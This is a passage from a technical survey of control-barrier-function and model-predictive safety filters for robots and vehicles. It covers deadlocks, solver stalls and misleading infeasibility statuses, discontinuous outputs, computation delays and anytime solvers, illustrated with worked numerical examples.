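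As in the disc example, the position of one robot relative to the other behaves like a single point that must stay out of a disc of radius 1 metre and whose goal is 4 metres from the disc's center. If both robots steer straight at their goals, the deadlock is a saddle, and a slight sideways offset lets them pass. If they correct sideways errors more than five times as strongly as they close the distance to their goals, the deadlock is stable, so it lasts. Robots that keep to a lane might do this. With a ratio of six, the line between the robots would have to turn by about 37 degrees before they could get past each other.

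### Safe on the gauge, diverging elsewhere

The barrier condition controls only h. If the state has more variables than h and its relevant derivatives determine, the others can grow without limit while h stays positive. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three state variables:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u, x₃′ = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

The safety requirement is x₁ ≥ 0. The filter enforces it through a second-order condition, which with the chosen gains also keeps 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Adding these two inequalities gives 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so once x₃ is positive, it grows at least as fast as e^t. In the simulation, the main controller stabilized the system and kept x₁ ≥ 0 without the filter. The filter intervened because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier condition allows, and its corrections made x₃ grow without bound.

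The requirement itself causes some of the divergence. The difference x₃ − x₁ changes at the rate (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. If x₃ starts above x₁, this difference grows exponentially under every controller that keeps x₁ nonnegative. If x₃ starts below x₁, a controller with unlimited input could satisfy the requirement and keep x₃ bounded, so any divergence is due to the filter. Mestres and colleagues use the same argument to show that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set that forces unbounded motion from some starting states.

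Control engineers call a system minimum phase if its remaining variables settle down while a controller holds the output at zero. Choi and colleagues adapt this idea to barrier functions, which only have to stay nonnegative. Their condition is that a nonnegative signal can stabilize the remaining variables. This signal is the amount by which the command exceeds the minimum that the barrier condition requires. If the condition holds and the barrier gains are large enough, a suitable controller keeps the whole state bounded.

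A filter can still be unsafe to use when the condition holds. In a simulation of a pole on a cart, the condition held and the ordinary filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away. A controller designed to stabilize the cart stopped the drift with a gain of 10 but not with a gain of 2. The theory also assumes unlimited inputs.

Kiss and colleagues fully analyzed the simplest case, which has two state variables, a stable nominal loop and one linear constraint. The outcome depends on the rate z at which deviations of the remaining variable grow while the system stays on the constraint boundary. If z is negative, the filtered system returns to its target from every starting state with any gain. If z is positive, the filter creates a saddle on the boundary, and from some safe starting states the system diverges along the boundary while h approaches zero.

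Their main example is a car whose filter adds steering to keep the sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it goes, at or below 2 degrees. Without the filter, the modeled car is stable at every speed. The sign of z changes at 12.9 metres per second:

| | 10 m/s | 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| z, per second | −11.9 | 43.8 |
| Extra equilibrium on the boundary | none | a steady turn at 0.63 g |
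| Yaw rates from which a car with no sideslip recovers | all | −5 to 29 degrees per second |

At 30 metres per second, a car outside this range stays within its sideslip limit, but the filter keeps steering harder and the car keeps turning faster. An engineer who monitors only h would not detect this. On the boundary, deviations from the steady turn double about every 16 milliseconds.

### Getting the system moving again

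A small random push is enough to free a system stuck at a saddle point, but escaping a stable rest point requires changing the controller, and each proposed change has its own assumptions.

Tan and Dimarogonas give their QP a nominal command that already reduces V. Under a mild regularity condition, this removes all interior rest points except the goal, removes the boundary rest points where the input has no effect on h, and makes the goal locally stable. The other boundary rest points remain, so in their example with a disc-shaped obstacle, the robot can still stop behind the disc, whatever the value of p.

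Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada try to remove those remaining points by rotating V around the goal whenever the robot nears the boundary, so that the gradients of V and h never line up. In their simulations, the rest point on the obstacle disappeared. Their theorem requires as many independent inputs as state variables, a convex h, and a V that is not the same in all directions. The method also adds a constraint to the QP, and Tan and Dimarogonas point out that the enlarged problem is only assumed to be feasible. The later paper *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) reshapes V instead, using conditions for quadratic functions and two classes of systems.

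Loosening the barrier condition until the robot moves is riskier. Reis and Aguiar describe an earlier method that resolves deadlocks by perturbing the constraints, and warn that it can let the system leave the safe set if the deadlock is on the boundary. Deadlocks caused by a safety filter are normally on the boundary, since the filter's undesired equilibria all lie there.

A more direct remedy tells the robot to go around. Gonçalves, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function*, add the circulation constraint

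T(x)ᵀu ≥ β(D(x)),

where D is the distance to the obstacle and T is a unit vector along its surface, in a direction fixed in advance. The function β is positive near the obstacle, so the robot must move around it there, and negative farther away, where the constraint no longer matters.

With β(D) = 0.5 − D and counterclockwise circulation, the filter's command at (3, 0) in the disc example changes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5). The trap disappears even with the nominal command (−x₁, −4x₂). By the theorem of Gonçalves and colleagues, the only rest points left besides the goal are those where β = 0 and the nominal command points exactly against the prescribed circulation. This example has one, a saddle at about (0.57, −0.45), so the obstacle still has its unavoidable rest point but no longer traps trajectories from a whole region.

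The method assumes:

- a single obstacle, into which the designer must merge all the others;
- direct control of velocity, with a bounded nominal command and enough speed available in every direction;
- a space with an even number of dimensions, because on an ordinary sphere no continuous field of surface directions exists without a point where it vanishes.

The merged obstacle can have a complicated shape, and the prescribed direction may be the long way around it.

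A global planner plans further ahead than any of these filters. For the disc, it could send the robot first to (2, 1.5) and then to the origin. At (3, 0) the nominal command is then (−1, 1.5), and the filter removes only the first component, so the robot slides upward and gets past the disc. Because the command depends on the next waypoint as well as the robot's position, the planner can avoid the topological obstruction to a continuous controller that depends on position alone.

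But the planner needs a map that matches the filter on which gaps are passable. If the planner routes the robot through a gap that is too narrow for the filter, the robot gets stuck at the entrance. The planner must also be able to abandon a blocked route, which the single-route filter in Jun and Joa's parking simulations could not do. With several robots, the planners must coordinate which robot goes first or on which side to pass, or the deadlock may just move elsewhere.

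### When being stuck becomes unsafe

A warehouse robot that stands still on an empty floor loses time. According to Reis and Aguiar, it can also be in danger, because a stable rest point can be arbitrarily close to the unsafe set. The robot then stays where its safety margin is smallest, so a disturbance that would be harmless elsewhere can push it over the boundary. Designers respond with larger margins, which can close off narrow passages and create new places to get stuck.

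Stopping may not be safe if other objects are moving, as Kim's simulations with moving obstacles showed. A robot pinned against a wall by its own nominal command has fewer ways to avoid an approaching vehicle than one in the open. The wall and vehicle constraints can then conflict, so getting stuck can lead to infeasibility.

Premise 1 also fails when hidden variables diverge. For example, the filter of Kiss and colleagues can hold the sideslip limit only while it can keep increasing the steering angle, and a real car can't do that once it reaches the limit of its steering or tires.

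A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a filter that keeps it out of restricted airspace can leave it circling at the edge until it runs out of fuel, even though h ≥ 0 the whole time. Because fuel is limited, reaching a runway is a matter of safety as well as progress. The designer can make it a safety constraint by including fuel in the state and limiting the safe set to states from which the aircraft can still reach a runway. Circling for too long would then take the aircraft out of the safe set. This set is harder to compute because the designer needs to know how much fuel a route around the restricted airspace requires.

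## When a solution exists and the solver fails to find it

Engineers often say that a robot stuck behind an obstacle is in a local minimum, even when the solver has solved its problem correctly, as it does for the robot behind the disc. A solver can also get stuck in a local minimum of its optimization problem, and often that does not threaten safety either.

*Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives a small example in which stopping at a local minimum does not compromise safety. The problem is to minimize (x − 1)(x + 1)x² − θx for x between −0.75 and 0.75. At θ = 0.3, the best point is x = 0.75, with an objective value of about −0.47, but there is also a local minimum near x = −0.61, with a value of about −0.05. IPOPT, a widely used solver for nonlinear problems, finds the better point when it starts at 0 and the worse one when it starts at −1. Both points are within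 the limits, so a safety layer that returned the worse one would perform less well but keep its guarantee.

A solver stalls when it stops without a usable answer even though the problem has a solution. The guarantee fails if the solver stalls at a point that violates the constraints.

### Stuck at a violated constraint

Suppose a command u between −3 and 3 must satisfy u³ − 3u + 3 ≤ 0, and the nominal command is 2. When the left side is positive, its value is the size of the violation.

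| u | −3 | −2.104 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u³ − 3u + 3 | −15 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Every command from −3 to about −2.104 is permitted. A search that starts at u = 2 and keeps reducing the violation moves left until it reaches u = 1, where the violation is 1. It stops there because a small step in either direction increases the violation. To reach the permitted commands, it would have to pass through u = −1, where the violation is 5.

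*A primal-dual interior-point method capable of rapidly detecting infeasibility for nonlinear programs* (Dai, Liu and Sun, 2018) calls such a point an infeasible stationary point. The point violates the constraints, and the derivative of half the squared violation is zero there. At u = 1, the derivative is zero because it equals the violation, 1, times the slope of the constraint, 0.

A predictive filter solves for a whole plan, but the geometry can be similar. Suppose the solver's current guess runs between two obstacles, through a gap slightly too narrow for the robot. Shifting the plan to either side pushes it deeper into one of the obstacles. A plan around both obstacles would be safe, but the solver may have to increase the constraint violation to reach it.

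### How nonlinear solvers get stuck

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) turns a nonlinear problem into a series of QPs. At each guess it replaces every constraint with a linear approximation, solves the resulting QP and uses the solution as the next guess. For the cubic constraint, the series starts like this:

| Guess | Violation | Linearized constraint | Next guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | u ≤ 1.444 | 1.444 |
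| 1.444 | 1.68 | u ≤ 0.929 | 0.929 |
| 0.929 | 1.01 | u ≥ 3.394 | none within the input limits |

The third QP is infeasible even though the original problem is feasible. *Fuel-optimal Boost-Back Guidance via Successive Convexification with a Terminal Constraint* (2026) calls this artificial infeasibility and describes an extreme case. A returning rocket booster has to steer its impact point, where it would come down without further thrust, onto a target on the Earth's surface. The linearized impact point is confined to the plane tangent to the globe at the current guess. That plane touches the globe only at the guess, so the linearized equations have no solution unless the guess is already on target.

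The usual remedy is to let the QP violate its constraints but penalize the violation. The rocket method adds a penalized buffer to the impact-point equations. *OpenSQP* (2025) adds an auxiliary variable with a penalty weight of a million. SNOPT, another SQP solver, switches to what Stanford University's *EXIT conditions* calls elastic mode. But in the cubic example, a large penalty alone would send the guess from 0.929 to 3, then back to 2, and so on forever. Solvers therefore also shorten or reject steps that worsen a combined measure of the objective and the constraint violation. With this safeguard, the guesses settle near u = 1. The elastic solver gets an answer at every stage, but its final answer still violates the original constraint. So does any final rocket trajectory with a nonzero buffer.

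Convergence proofs for these methods typically guarantee only a stationary point, which may be infeasible. *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP for Certified Nonholonomic Motion Planning* (2026) reports that Luo and colleagues found errors in the original proof for SCvx, a well-known method in this family, and needed stricter assumptions to repair it. *Agile Tradespace Exploration for Space Rendezvous Mission Design via Transformers* (2025) reports runs that do not converge and attributes them to problems that have no solution, numerical instability when penalty weights grow very large, inaccurate linearization and the iteration limit.

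Interior-point solvers can also fail when a solution exists. They give each constraint a slack variable that must stay positive, and add a logarithmic term to the cost that grows without limit as the slack approaches zero. To keep the slacks positive, the solver has to cut some steps short. Dai and colleagues point out that these shortened steps can make the method fail even on a well-posed problem.

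If the interior-point solver IPOPT stops making progress in its ordinary search, it enters the feasibility restoration phase described by Wächter and Biegler (2004) in *On the Implementation of an Interior-Point Filter Line-Search Algorithm*. It then concentrates on reducing the violation, which in the cubic example leads from u = 2 to u = 1. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) uses a similar phase and states that this phase may not find an acceptable point. In that case, it should at least converge to a locally infeasible point.

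### What an "infeasible" status proves

When restoration ends at such a point, IPOPT returns the status Infeasible_Problem_Detected. IPOPT's COIN-OR documentation gives the accompanying message as "Converged to a point of local infeasibility. Problem may be infeasible." A safety layer that reads only the status code will miss that the problem may still be feasible. The commercial solver Knitro has a similar code, −200, and Artelys' *Return codes* recommends trying other starting points if the user believes the problem is feasible. IPOPT has a separate message for a restoration phase that finds no acceptable feasible point. AIMMS's *IPOPT Troubleshooting* lists highly degenerate problems among the causes.

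A verdict of infeasibility is more reliable for convex QPs, because OSQP bases it on a certificate of infeasibility. OSQP's *Status values and errors* also lists "inaccurate" versions of the solver's verdicts, which it returns when the result passes only with tolerances ten times looser than requested.

| Status | What happened | Does it prove infeasibility? |
|---|---|---|
| IPOPT: Infeasible_Problem_Detected | the search settled at a local minimum of the violation | no |
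| IPOPT: Restoration Failed | the restoration phase found no acceptable feasible point | no |
| Knitro: −200 | the search could not reduce the violation further | no |
| OSQP: primal infeasible | the solver found a certificate | yes, within its tolerance |
| OSQP: primal infeasible inaccurate | the certificate passed only the looser test | not reliably |

A layer can check a proposed command by putting it into the constraints, and it can check a certificate with a little arithmetic, but it has no comparable way to check a nonlinear solver's report of infeasibility. If it accepts a false report, it gives up a safe plan and triggers the fallback unnecessarily. If it ignores the report and applies the solver's last guess, the machine receives a command that violates the constraints. Dai and colleagues designed their method to reach an infeasible stationary point quickly, which would leave more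 time for a fallback, but the finding of infeasibility is still only local.

### Restarts and warm starts

In the cubic example, a search reaches a permitted command if it starts below −1 but ends at u = 1 if it starts above −1. A third of the interval from −3 to 3 lies below −1, so the probability that every start fails is 13 percent with five random starts and 1.7 percent with ten. For a plan with dozens of inputs, the share of good starting points is unknown and may be very small. More restarts raise the chance of finding a solution, but even a hundred failures don't prove that none exists. According to Artelys' *Feasibility and infeasibility*, only a global solver can avoid locally infeasible points altogether. Global solvers are generally too slow for a control loop.

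A warm start uses an earlier answer as the solver's first guess. For a predictive filter, the natural choice is the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* recommends this plan because it is feasible and probably close to the new optimum, so the solver needs fewer iterations. The shifted plan also protects against a stall, because the filter can keep it unless the solver returns another plan that passes a constraint check.

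This protection is missing at the first step of a run and whenever a new obstacle or a disturbance makes the shifted plan infeasible. Warm starts also make the solver's answer depend on its earlier ones. In the example from *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, the worse local minimum exists until θ reaches about 0.54. A solver that always starts from its previous answer can follow that minimum as θ rises, then jump to the other side when the minimum disappears. If the solver previously stalled at u = 1, starting there again makes no progress.

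### Convex problems at the limit of control authority

In a convex QP, the total constraint violation is a convex function, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum of violation when a feasible point exists. The remaining failures are numerical and tend to occur where the feasible set is smallest. At p = 0.5 and v = −1, the cart has exactly one permitted acceleration, a = 1. If rounding turns the requirement into a ≥ 1.0000001, the problem has no solution. Conversely, a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 may accept an answer when the problem has no solution.

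Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, remove much of this uncertainty for filters with one barrier condition. They write the condition as

c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ ≥ b,

where each actuator uᵢ has its own lower and upper limit. To make the left side as large as possible, each actuator goes to whichever of its limits helps more. The result is

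M = Σ max(cᵢ uᵢ,min, cᵢ uᵢ,max),

and the problem is feasible exactly when b ≤ M.

The optimal command is nearly as easy to find. Take two actuators with limits of −1 and 1, coefficients 2 and 1, equal weights and a nominal command of zero. Then M = 3, and suppose b = 2.8. Without limits, the smallest correction is proportional to the coefficients, (1.12, 0.56). The first actuator can't deliver 1.12, so the algorithm fixes it at 1 and gives the remaining 0.8 to the second, which makes the optimal command (1, 0.8). An actuator that reaches its helpful limit never has to leave it, so with n actuators the procedure takes at most n passes. If the nominal command itself exceeds the limits, a related algorithm needs at most 2n steps.

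These counts assume exact arithmetic. To allow for rounding, Autenrieb and colleagues propose checking the result with interval arithmetic, which computes bounds that are certain to contain the true value. The check has three possible verdicts:

- *Verified feasible*: even the lower bounds show that the command meets the barrier condition and the actuator limits.
- *Verified infeasible*: even the upper bound on M − b is negative.
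- *Unresolved*: the bounds are too wide to decide.

If the optimal command fails the check, the layer can try the command that sets each actuator to whichever limit helps satisfy the constraint. Near b = M, this command may also fail. In that case, "unresolved" is the correct verdict, and the layer still needs a fallback.

The benchmark compared the algorithms with two general-purpose MATLAB methods on 2,560 random problems with 4 to 32 inputs, of which 1,920 were feasible. The interior-point method failed on seven of the feasible problems, all near b = M, and in five of those it could not compute a search direction. These failures probably occurred because interior-point methods approach a solution from inside the constraints, and the feasible region has almost no interior near b = M. The active-set method, which guesses which constraints hold with equality, solved all 1,920 feasible problems,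 as did the new algorithm. The new algorithm also recognized all 640 infeasible problems.

The rate of seven failures in 1,920 does not estimate how often a filter would fail in service, because two thirds of the feasible problems lay exactly at the limit or within about one part in ten billion of it. But a safety layer reaches this limit in emergencies, when a failed solve does the most harm. The benchmark used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it did not test the three-verdict check. The method also covers only one barrier condition, so it could not help the robot heading into a corner between two walls.

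Near the limit, the correct answer is itself sensitive to small errors in b. If the second coefficient in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, M would be 2.01. Once the first actuator reached its limit, the second would have to supply the rest, and an error of 0.0001 in b would change the second actuator's command by 0.01.

### When the correct output jumps or grows without bound

Premise 4 requires a well-defined closed loop, and a perfect solver does not ensure one. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023), in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, show what can go wrong with a system like the cart. Its position x₁ and velocity x₂ must stay within the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and the nominal command is zero. With h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², we get

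ḣ = −2x₂(x₁ + u).

On the right-hand edge of the disc, a cart moving outward needs u ≤ −x₁, so the filter commands about −1 however slowly the cart moves. At (1, 0), where the cart is at rest, u has no effect on ḣ and the filter commands 0, so its output is discontinuous there.

In a second version, the effect of the input is proportional to the square of the velocity, as with an air brake. The requirement on the edge becomes u ≤ −x₁/x₂², so the filter must command about −100 at a velocity of 0.1 and about −10,000 at 0.01. With an input limit of 100, the QP is infeasible at outward velocities below about 0.1, so premise 1 fails too.

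A continuous safe controller exists in the first version but not in the second. With a nominal command of zero, the filter picks the smallest safe input at each state. If that input grows without bound, so does the input of every other safe controller, and none can be continuous. If it only jumps, a continuous safe controller may exist. In the first version, u = −x₁ is one. It acts like a spring, keeps ḣ at zero and never exceeds 1 within the disc. As a safety layer, however, it would intervene even when nothing was wrong.

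Alyaseen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable α, jumps can occur only at boundary states where neither the input nor the system's own drift changes h at that moment. These states depend on the safe set and the dynamics, so choosing another h for the same set does not remove them. In most cases, a test based on a small linear equation can be used to determine whether the output stays bounded near such a state.

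Two conditions restore continuity when the safe set is bounded. The first requires that some input satisfy the barrier condition slightly outside the safe set as well as inside it. The disc fails this condition because no input can increase h for a cart at rest just beyond (1, 0). The second requires the drift to increase h at every boundary point where the input has no effect on h.

With several constraints, the usual requirement is Slater's condition, which requires that at each state some input satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. It fails at b = M, where the only permitted inputs meet the barrier condition with equality. Mestres and colleagues describe a linear program that tests whether the condition holds before the filter solves its QP. For smooth problems with a strongly convex cost, Slater's condition makes the output continuous. If there is only one input and the constraints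 are linear, the QP's output is also locally Lipschitz.

With more inputs, continuity may not be enough for the safety theorem. Mestres and colleagues use Robinson's counterexample to build a system in which two trajectories, (t/2, 0) and (t/2, t²/8), start at the origin and obey the same equations. If the safe set is x₂ ≤ 0, the velocity never points out of the set at any state in it, yet the second trajectory leaves immediately. Their invariance theorem excludes such cases by requiring that, near each state, the number of linearly independent coefficient vectors in any group of constraints stays constant. In Robinson's example, the coefficient vectors of four constraints are independent almost everywhere but become dependent where x₁ = 0.

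### Safety without continuity

A designer can instead use a safety theorem that does not require a continuous controller. *Control Barrier Functions for Collision Avoidance Between Strongly Convex Regions* (Thirugnanam, Zeng and Sreenath, 2023) proves one for robots and obstacles with convex shapes, where h is the squared distance between them. If the QP has a solution wherever h > 0, then any measurable controller that always returns a feasible command, even a suboptimal one, keeps every trajectory safe. Measurability is a mild technical condition that practical controllers meet.

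The reasoning also works for the first disc, where an input of size 1 is enough at every state. A cart that starts inside the disc never reaches the edge in finite time, so it never reaches the state where the output jumps. The reasoning does not work for the second disc under any fixed input limit.

*Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes, 2024) uses a more general condition that also covers systems whose own dynamics jump, for example because of friction. At a jump, the system may move in any direction that averages those on either side, and the barrier condition must hold for these directions too. It must also hold in a small region outside the safe set, which rules out Robinson-type escapes like the one above.

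Thirugnanam and colleagues acknowledge that a discontinuous command can make the system chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. Chattering can undermine safety on a digital controller, as it did in Brunke and colleagues' quadrotor simulation.

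## When the answer arrives too late

A correct command can still fail to prevent a collision if it comes late. Suppose the cart is moving toward the wall at 1 metre per second when the safety layer starts computing, and the right command is full braking. If braking starts at once, the cart stops within 0.5 metres. But if the solver takes 0.1 seconds, and the motor keeps following an old command that accelerates the cart toward the wall at the input limit, the cart travels 0.105 metres and reaches 1.1 metres per second before it starts to brake. It then needs another 0.605 metres to stop, for a total of 0.71 metres. If the cart was 0.5 metres from the wall when the solver started, it hits the wall at about 0.65 metres per second.

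The cost of a delay depends on the old command. The table gives the distance the cart needs from the moment the solve begins.

| Delay (s) | Old command −1 | Old command 0 | Old command 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

A filter that intervenes early is therefore less vulnerable to delay. At p = 0.71 and v = −1, the barrier filter with α(h) = h already requires a braking rate of 0.79, so its previous command is close to this rate and reusing it briefly does little harm. A predictive filter with a long horizon and steps of 0.1 seconds still allows a = −1 in this state, because full braking from the next step onward stops the cart just as it touches the wall. If the next answer comes one step late and the old command is still applied, the cart crashes.

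### Between one solve and the next

Premise 4 also requires safety between solves, which can fail even when every answer arrives on time. The predictive filter described earlier checks the state limits only at the planned steps. Suppose a step lasts half a second and the cart is 1 centimetre from the wall, moving toward it at 0.25 metres per second. Under the plan a = 1 followed by a = −0.5, the cart is 1 centimetre from the wall after one step and at rest 7.25 centimetres from it after two, and both positions are permitted. But the cart needs 3 centimetres to stop, so it hits the wall during the first step at 0.2 metres per second.

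Shorter steps reduce this error but give the solver less time, so they help with premise 4 while making premise 3 harder to meet. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that designers of barrier filters can also tighten the barrier condition to cover the time between updates.

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, analyze the safety of a highway driving planner that runs every 50 milliseconds. They require a new plan within 30 milliseconds and leave the other 20 for communication delays. At the planner's top speed of 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels 1.8 metres in 50 milliseconds.

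### Stopping early with a safe plan in hand

When time runs out, the layer can stop the solver and use whatever it has found. Conrad and Schildbach sort solver results into four classes, and a time limit can lead to two of them. The solver may have a plan that satisfies the constraints but isn't optimal, or it may have neither a feasible plan nor a proof that none exists. Only the first result preserves the guarantee, because the guarantee requires a feasible plan but not an optimal one.

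Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings developed suboptimal MPC, which always keeps a feasible plan available. The controller builds the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility before the solver starts. The solver may replace this plan only with one that also satisfies every constraint and has no higher objective value. When time runs out, the controller applies the first input of the best plan it has. Makarow, Rösmann and Bertram (2021) stress in *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking* that feasibility and stability then depend on this warm start and require no minimum number of solver iterations.

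The condition on cost is meant to ensure stability. A safety filter doesn't need it, since the filter's cost changes with every nominal command. If the stored plan starts with full braking and the solver has no time to improve on it, the cart brakes more than necessary but stays safe.

Makarow and colleagues use this method to preserve recursive feasibility under move-blocking, which can otherwise lose it. Move-blocking makes the problem smaller by forcing several consecutive inputs to be equal. If inputs must come in equal pairs, (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 1) is a permitted plan, but one step later its shifted version is (−0.5, 1, 1, 0), which violates this rule. The blocked problem may then have no solution even though a safe plan exists. Their controller keeps the shifted plan in a buffer and applies it unless the solver finds a better blocked plan.

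When a new obstacle makes the shifted plan infeasible, the cart loses this protection, and the solver has to find a new plan from scratch when the cart has the least time.

### Why an interrupted solver may hold an unsafe answer

Many solvers satisfy the constraints only at the end of their run. A dual method, for example, penalizes the violation of each constraint and raises the penalty as long as the violation remains. For the cart at p = 1 and v = −1, the barrier condition requires an acceleration of at least 0.5, but the nominal command is −1. The table compares a dual method that halves the violation at each iteration with a method that starts from full braking and halves its distance to the optimum each time.

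| Iterations completed | Dual method | Method that starts from full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.563 |

Both methods' commands approach 0.5, but the dual method's command is unsafe whenever the layer interrupts it. In *A Convex Feasibility Approach to Anytime Model Predictive Control*, Bemporad, Bernardini and Patrinos (2015) note that researchers have found good bounds on the worst-case running time of some dual methods, but that these methods can return infeasible answers if interrupted. A solver with a proven time limit may therefore be unsafe to stop before that limit.

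An interior-point solver stopped early may satisfy some constraints while violating others. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) limited IPOPT to 90 milliseconds of processor time per solve in simulated traffic. The unfinished plans stayed within the limits on acceleration, steering and speed, but did not always satisfy the equations of motion. In a run of 50 scenarios, 1,102 solves reached the time limit. For each, they compared the next state in the plan with the state computed from the vehicle model for the same command. The median gap was below a millimetre, but 1% of the plans were off by more than 0.74 metres, and the worst was off by 15.5 metres.

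Their controller therefore passes each command through the vehicle model and uses the resulting state. This prevents the simulated car from making jumps that a real car could not make, but it does not check whether the command is safe. The solver may have evaluated the rest of the plan from a position the car cannot reach. Hajieghrary and colleagues do not claim formal safety for their controller, in which collision avoidance is a soft constraint.

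Real-time iteration stops early by design. At each control step, the controller runs one SQP iteration from its previous plan and applies the result. It does not iterate to convergence, because the next control step brings a new measurement and another QP.

A plan that satisfies the linearized constraints may violate the original ones. Suppose the cart's plan must end where the cart can still stop, so that p ≥ v²/2, and the previous plan ended at v = −1. Linearizing the constraint at that velocity gives p ≥ |v| − 0.5. A new plan that ends at p = 0.9 and v = −1.4 just meets this condition, but the cart needs 0.98 metres to stop. The error is half the square of the change in speed. If the planned final speed changes by only 0.1 between solves, the error is half a centimetre, which a small margin can cover. Real-time iteration is therefore least accurate when the situation changes suddenly and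 the new plan must differ greatly from the old one.

### Solvers that are safe to interrupt

An anytime method has a usable answer whenever it stops and improves that answer with more time. The controller of Bemporad and colleagues separates finding a feasible plan from finding a good one. An inner algorithm searches for any plan that satisfies the constraints and has an objective value below a given target. The outer algorithm lowers the target if the search succeeds and raises it if no such plan exists. When time runs out, the controller uses the best feasible plan it has found.

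To ensure progress, the controller adds up how far the planned states lie outside the target set and does not let this total rise from one control step to the next. Bemporad and colleagues prove that if the target set is control-invariant and the first problem has a solution, every later problem has one too and the system converges to the target set. The proof holds for any feasible plan the controller applies, however far it is from optimal. It also covers nonlinear systems, but their algorithm requires convex constraints and a linear model.

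The outer algorithm halves the range of possible costs at each pass, so it needs at most ten passes to narrow a range of 100 to 0.1. This does not limit the total running time, because each pass runs the inner search, which may take many iterations.

*ROTEC* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2022) presents a different method for a command governor, a safety layer that modifies the reference a controller tracks. The processor simulates an artificial dynamical system whose state is the current candidate answer. This state moves toward the optimum while a logarithmic barrier keeps it inside the constraints. In continuous time it never crosses them, so the answer is feasible whenever the computation stops.

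A processor has to simulate this motion in finite steps, and too large a step can jump over the barrier. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues report that the properties held in their numerical experiments when the steps were small enough, but they leave proving them for the discrete version to future work. A cautious implementation would check each new candidate against the constraints and keep the last one that passed.

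### Formulas in place of solvers

A formula can replace the solver even in a barrier filter with several constraints. Mestres and colleagues divide the states into regions according to which constraints the optimal command satisfies with equality (the active constraints) and derive a formula for each region.

The difficulty is finding the right region. If no more constraints can be active than there are inputs, there are at most 56 combinations of active constraints to check with 2 inputs and 10 constraints, but up to 768,212 with 6 inputs and 30 constraints. On random quadratic programs, trying every combination was faster on average than the solver OSQP when there were many inputs and few constraints, and slower when there were few inputs and many constraints.

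Their filter avoids most of these searches by first testing whether the previous region still applies. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, it had to search again at only 8 of 3,000 control steps. This greatly reduces the average work, but the longest step still includes a full search or a solver call. The filter needs that search when a constraint becomes active or inactive, for instance when the aircraft first comes close to a limit.

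Cinun, Tamba and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Experimental Validation of Closed-Form CBF-Based Safe Control for Stewart Platform*, avoid the search by merging the constraints on a Stewart platform, a plate on six adjustable legs like the base of a flight simulator. They combine all position limits into one smooth function and all velocity limits into another, which leaves four cases to distinguish. They compared this filter with a QP filter on the real platform while the plate moved between set positions for 60 seconds. A laptop logged the computation times in the four periods when the safety constraints were active.

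| Filter | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| QP | 4.98 ms | 13.72 ms |
| Closed-form | 0.58 ms | 2.43 ms |

Both filters kept the platform within its limits, but the test's timing was not demanding, since at the highest permitted speed the plate moves only 0.14 millimetres during the longest QP solve. The closed-form filter leaves out the actuator limits. When both merged constraints need correction, its formula breaks down if the plate is at rest or the two constraints act on the legs in the same direction.

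The formula does almost the same arithmetic at every step, but its longest computation time was four times its average, so most of that variation must come from the computer. The finite-step QP algorithm of Autenrieb and colleagues likewise limits the number of passes, but not the time a busy processor takes to complete them.

### Budgeting for the delay

A filter can also account for the delay. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues use a common scheduling rule in *ROTEC*, where the machine applies each answer exactly one period after the measurement, even if the answer is ready sooner. The delay is then constant, and the model can include the command still in force. For the cart at p = 0.71 and v = −1, with an old command of −1 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the filter would plan from p = 0.605 and v = −1.1, where full braking is just enough.

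In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) develop a delay-aware barrier filter for linear systems with bounded disturbances. They assume that every solve finishes within a known time T and apply its answer exactly T after the solve begins. The residual of a command is the amount by which it violates the barrier condition, so a command with a negative residual satisfies the condition with a margin. Let a be a limit on how fast the residual of the current command can rise, and b the same limit for the new command.

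The old command may become unsafe before its replacement takes effect, so the filter starts a new solve before the old command's residual rises above −aT. The new command may also become unsafe before the machine applies it, because the solver computed it for an earlier state. The filter therefore requires the new command to meet the barrier condition with a margin δ. This margin must cover both the wait for this command and the wait for the next one, so δ must exceed (a + b)T plus a small reserve for triggering the next solve.

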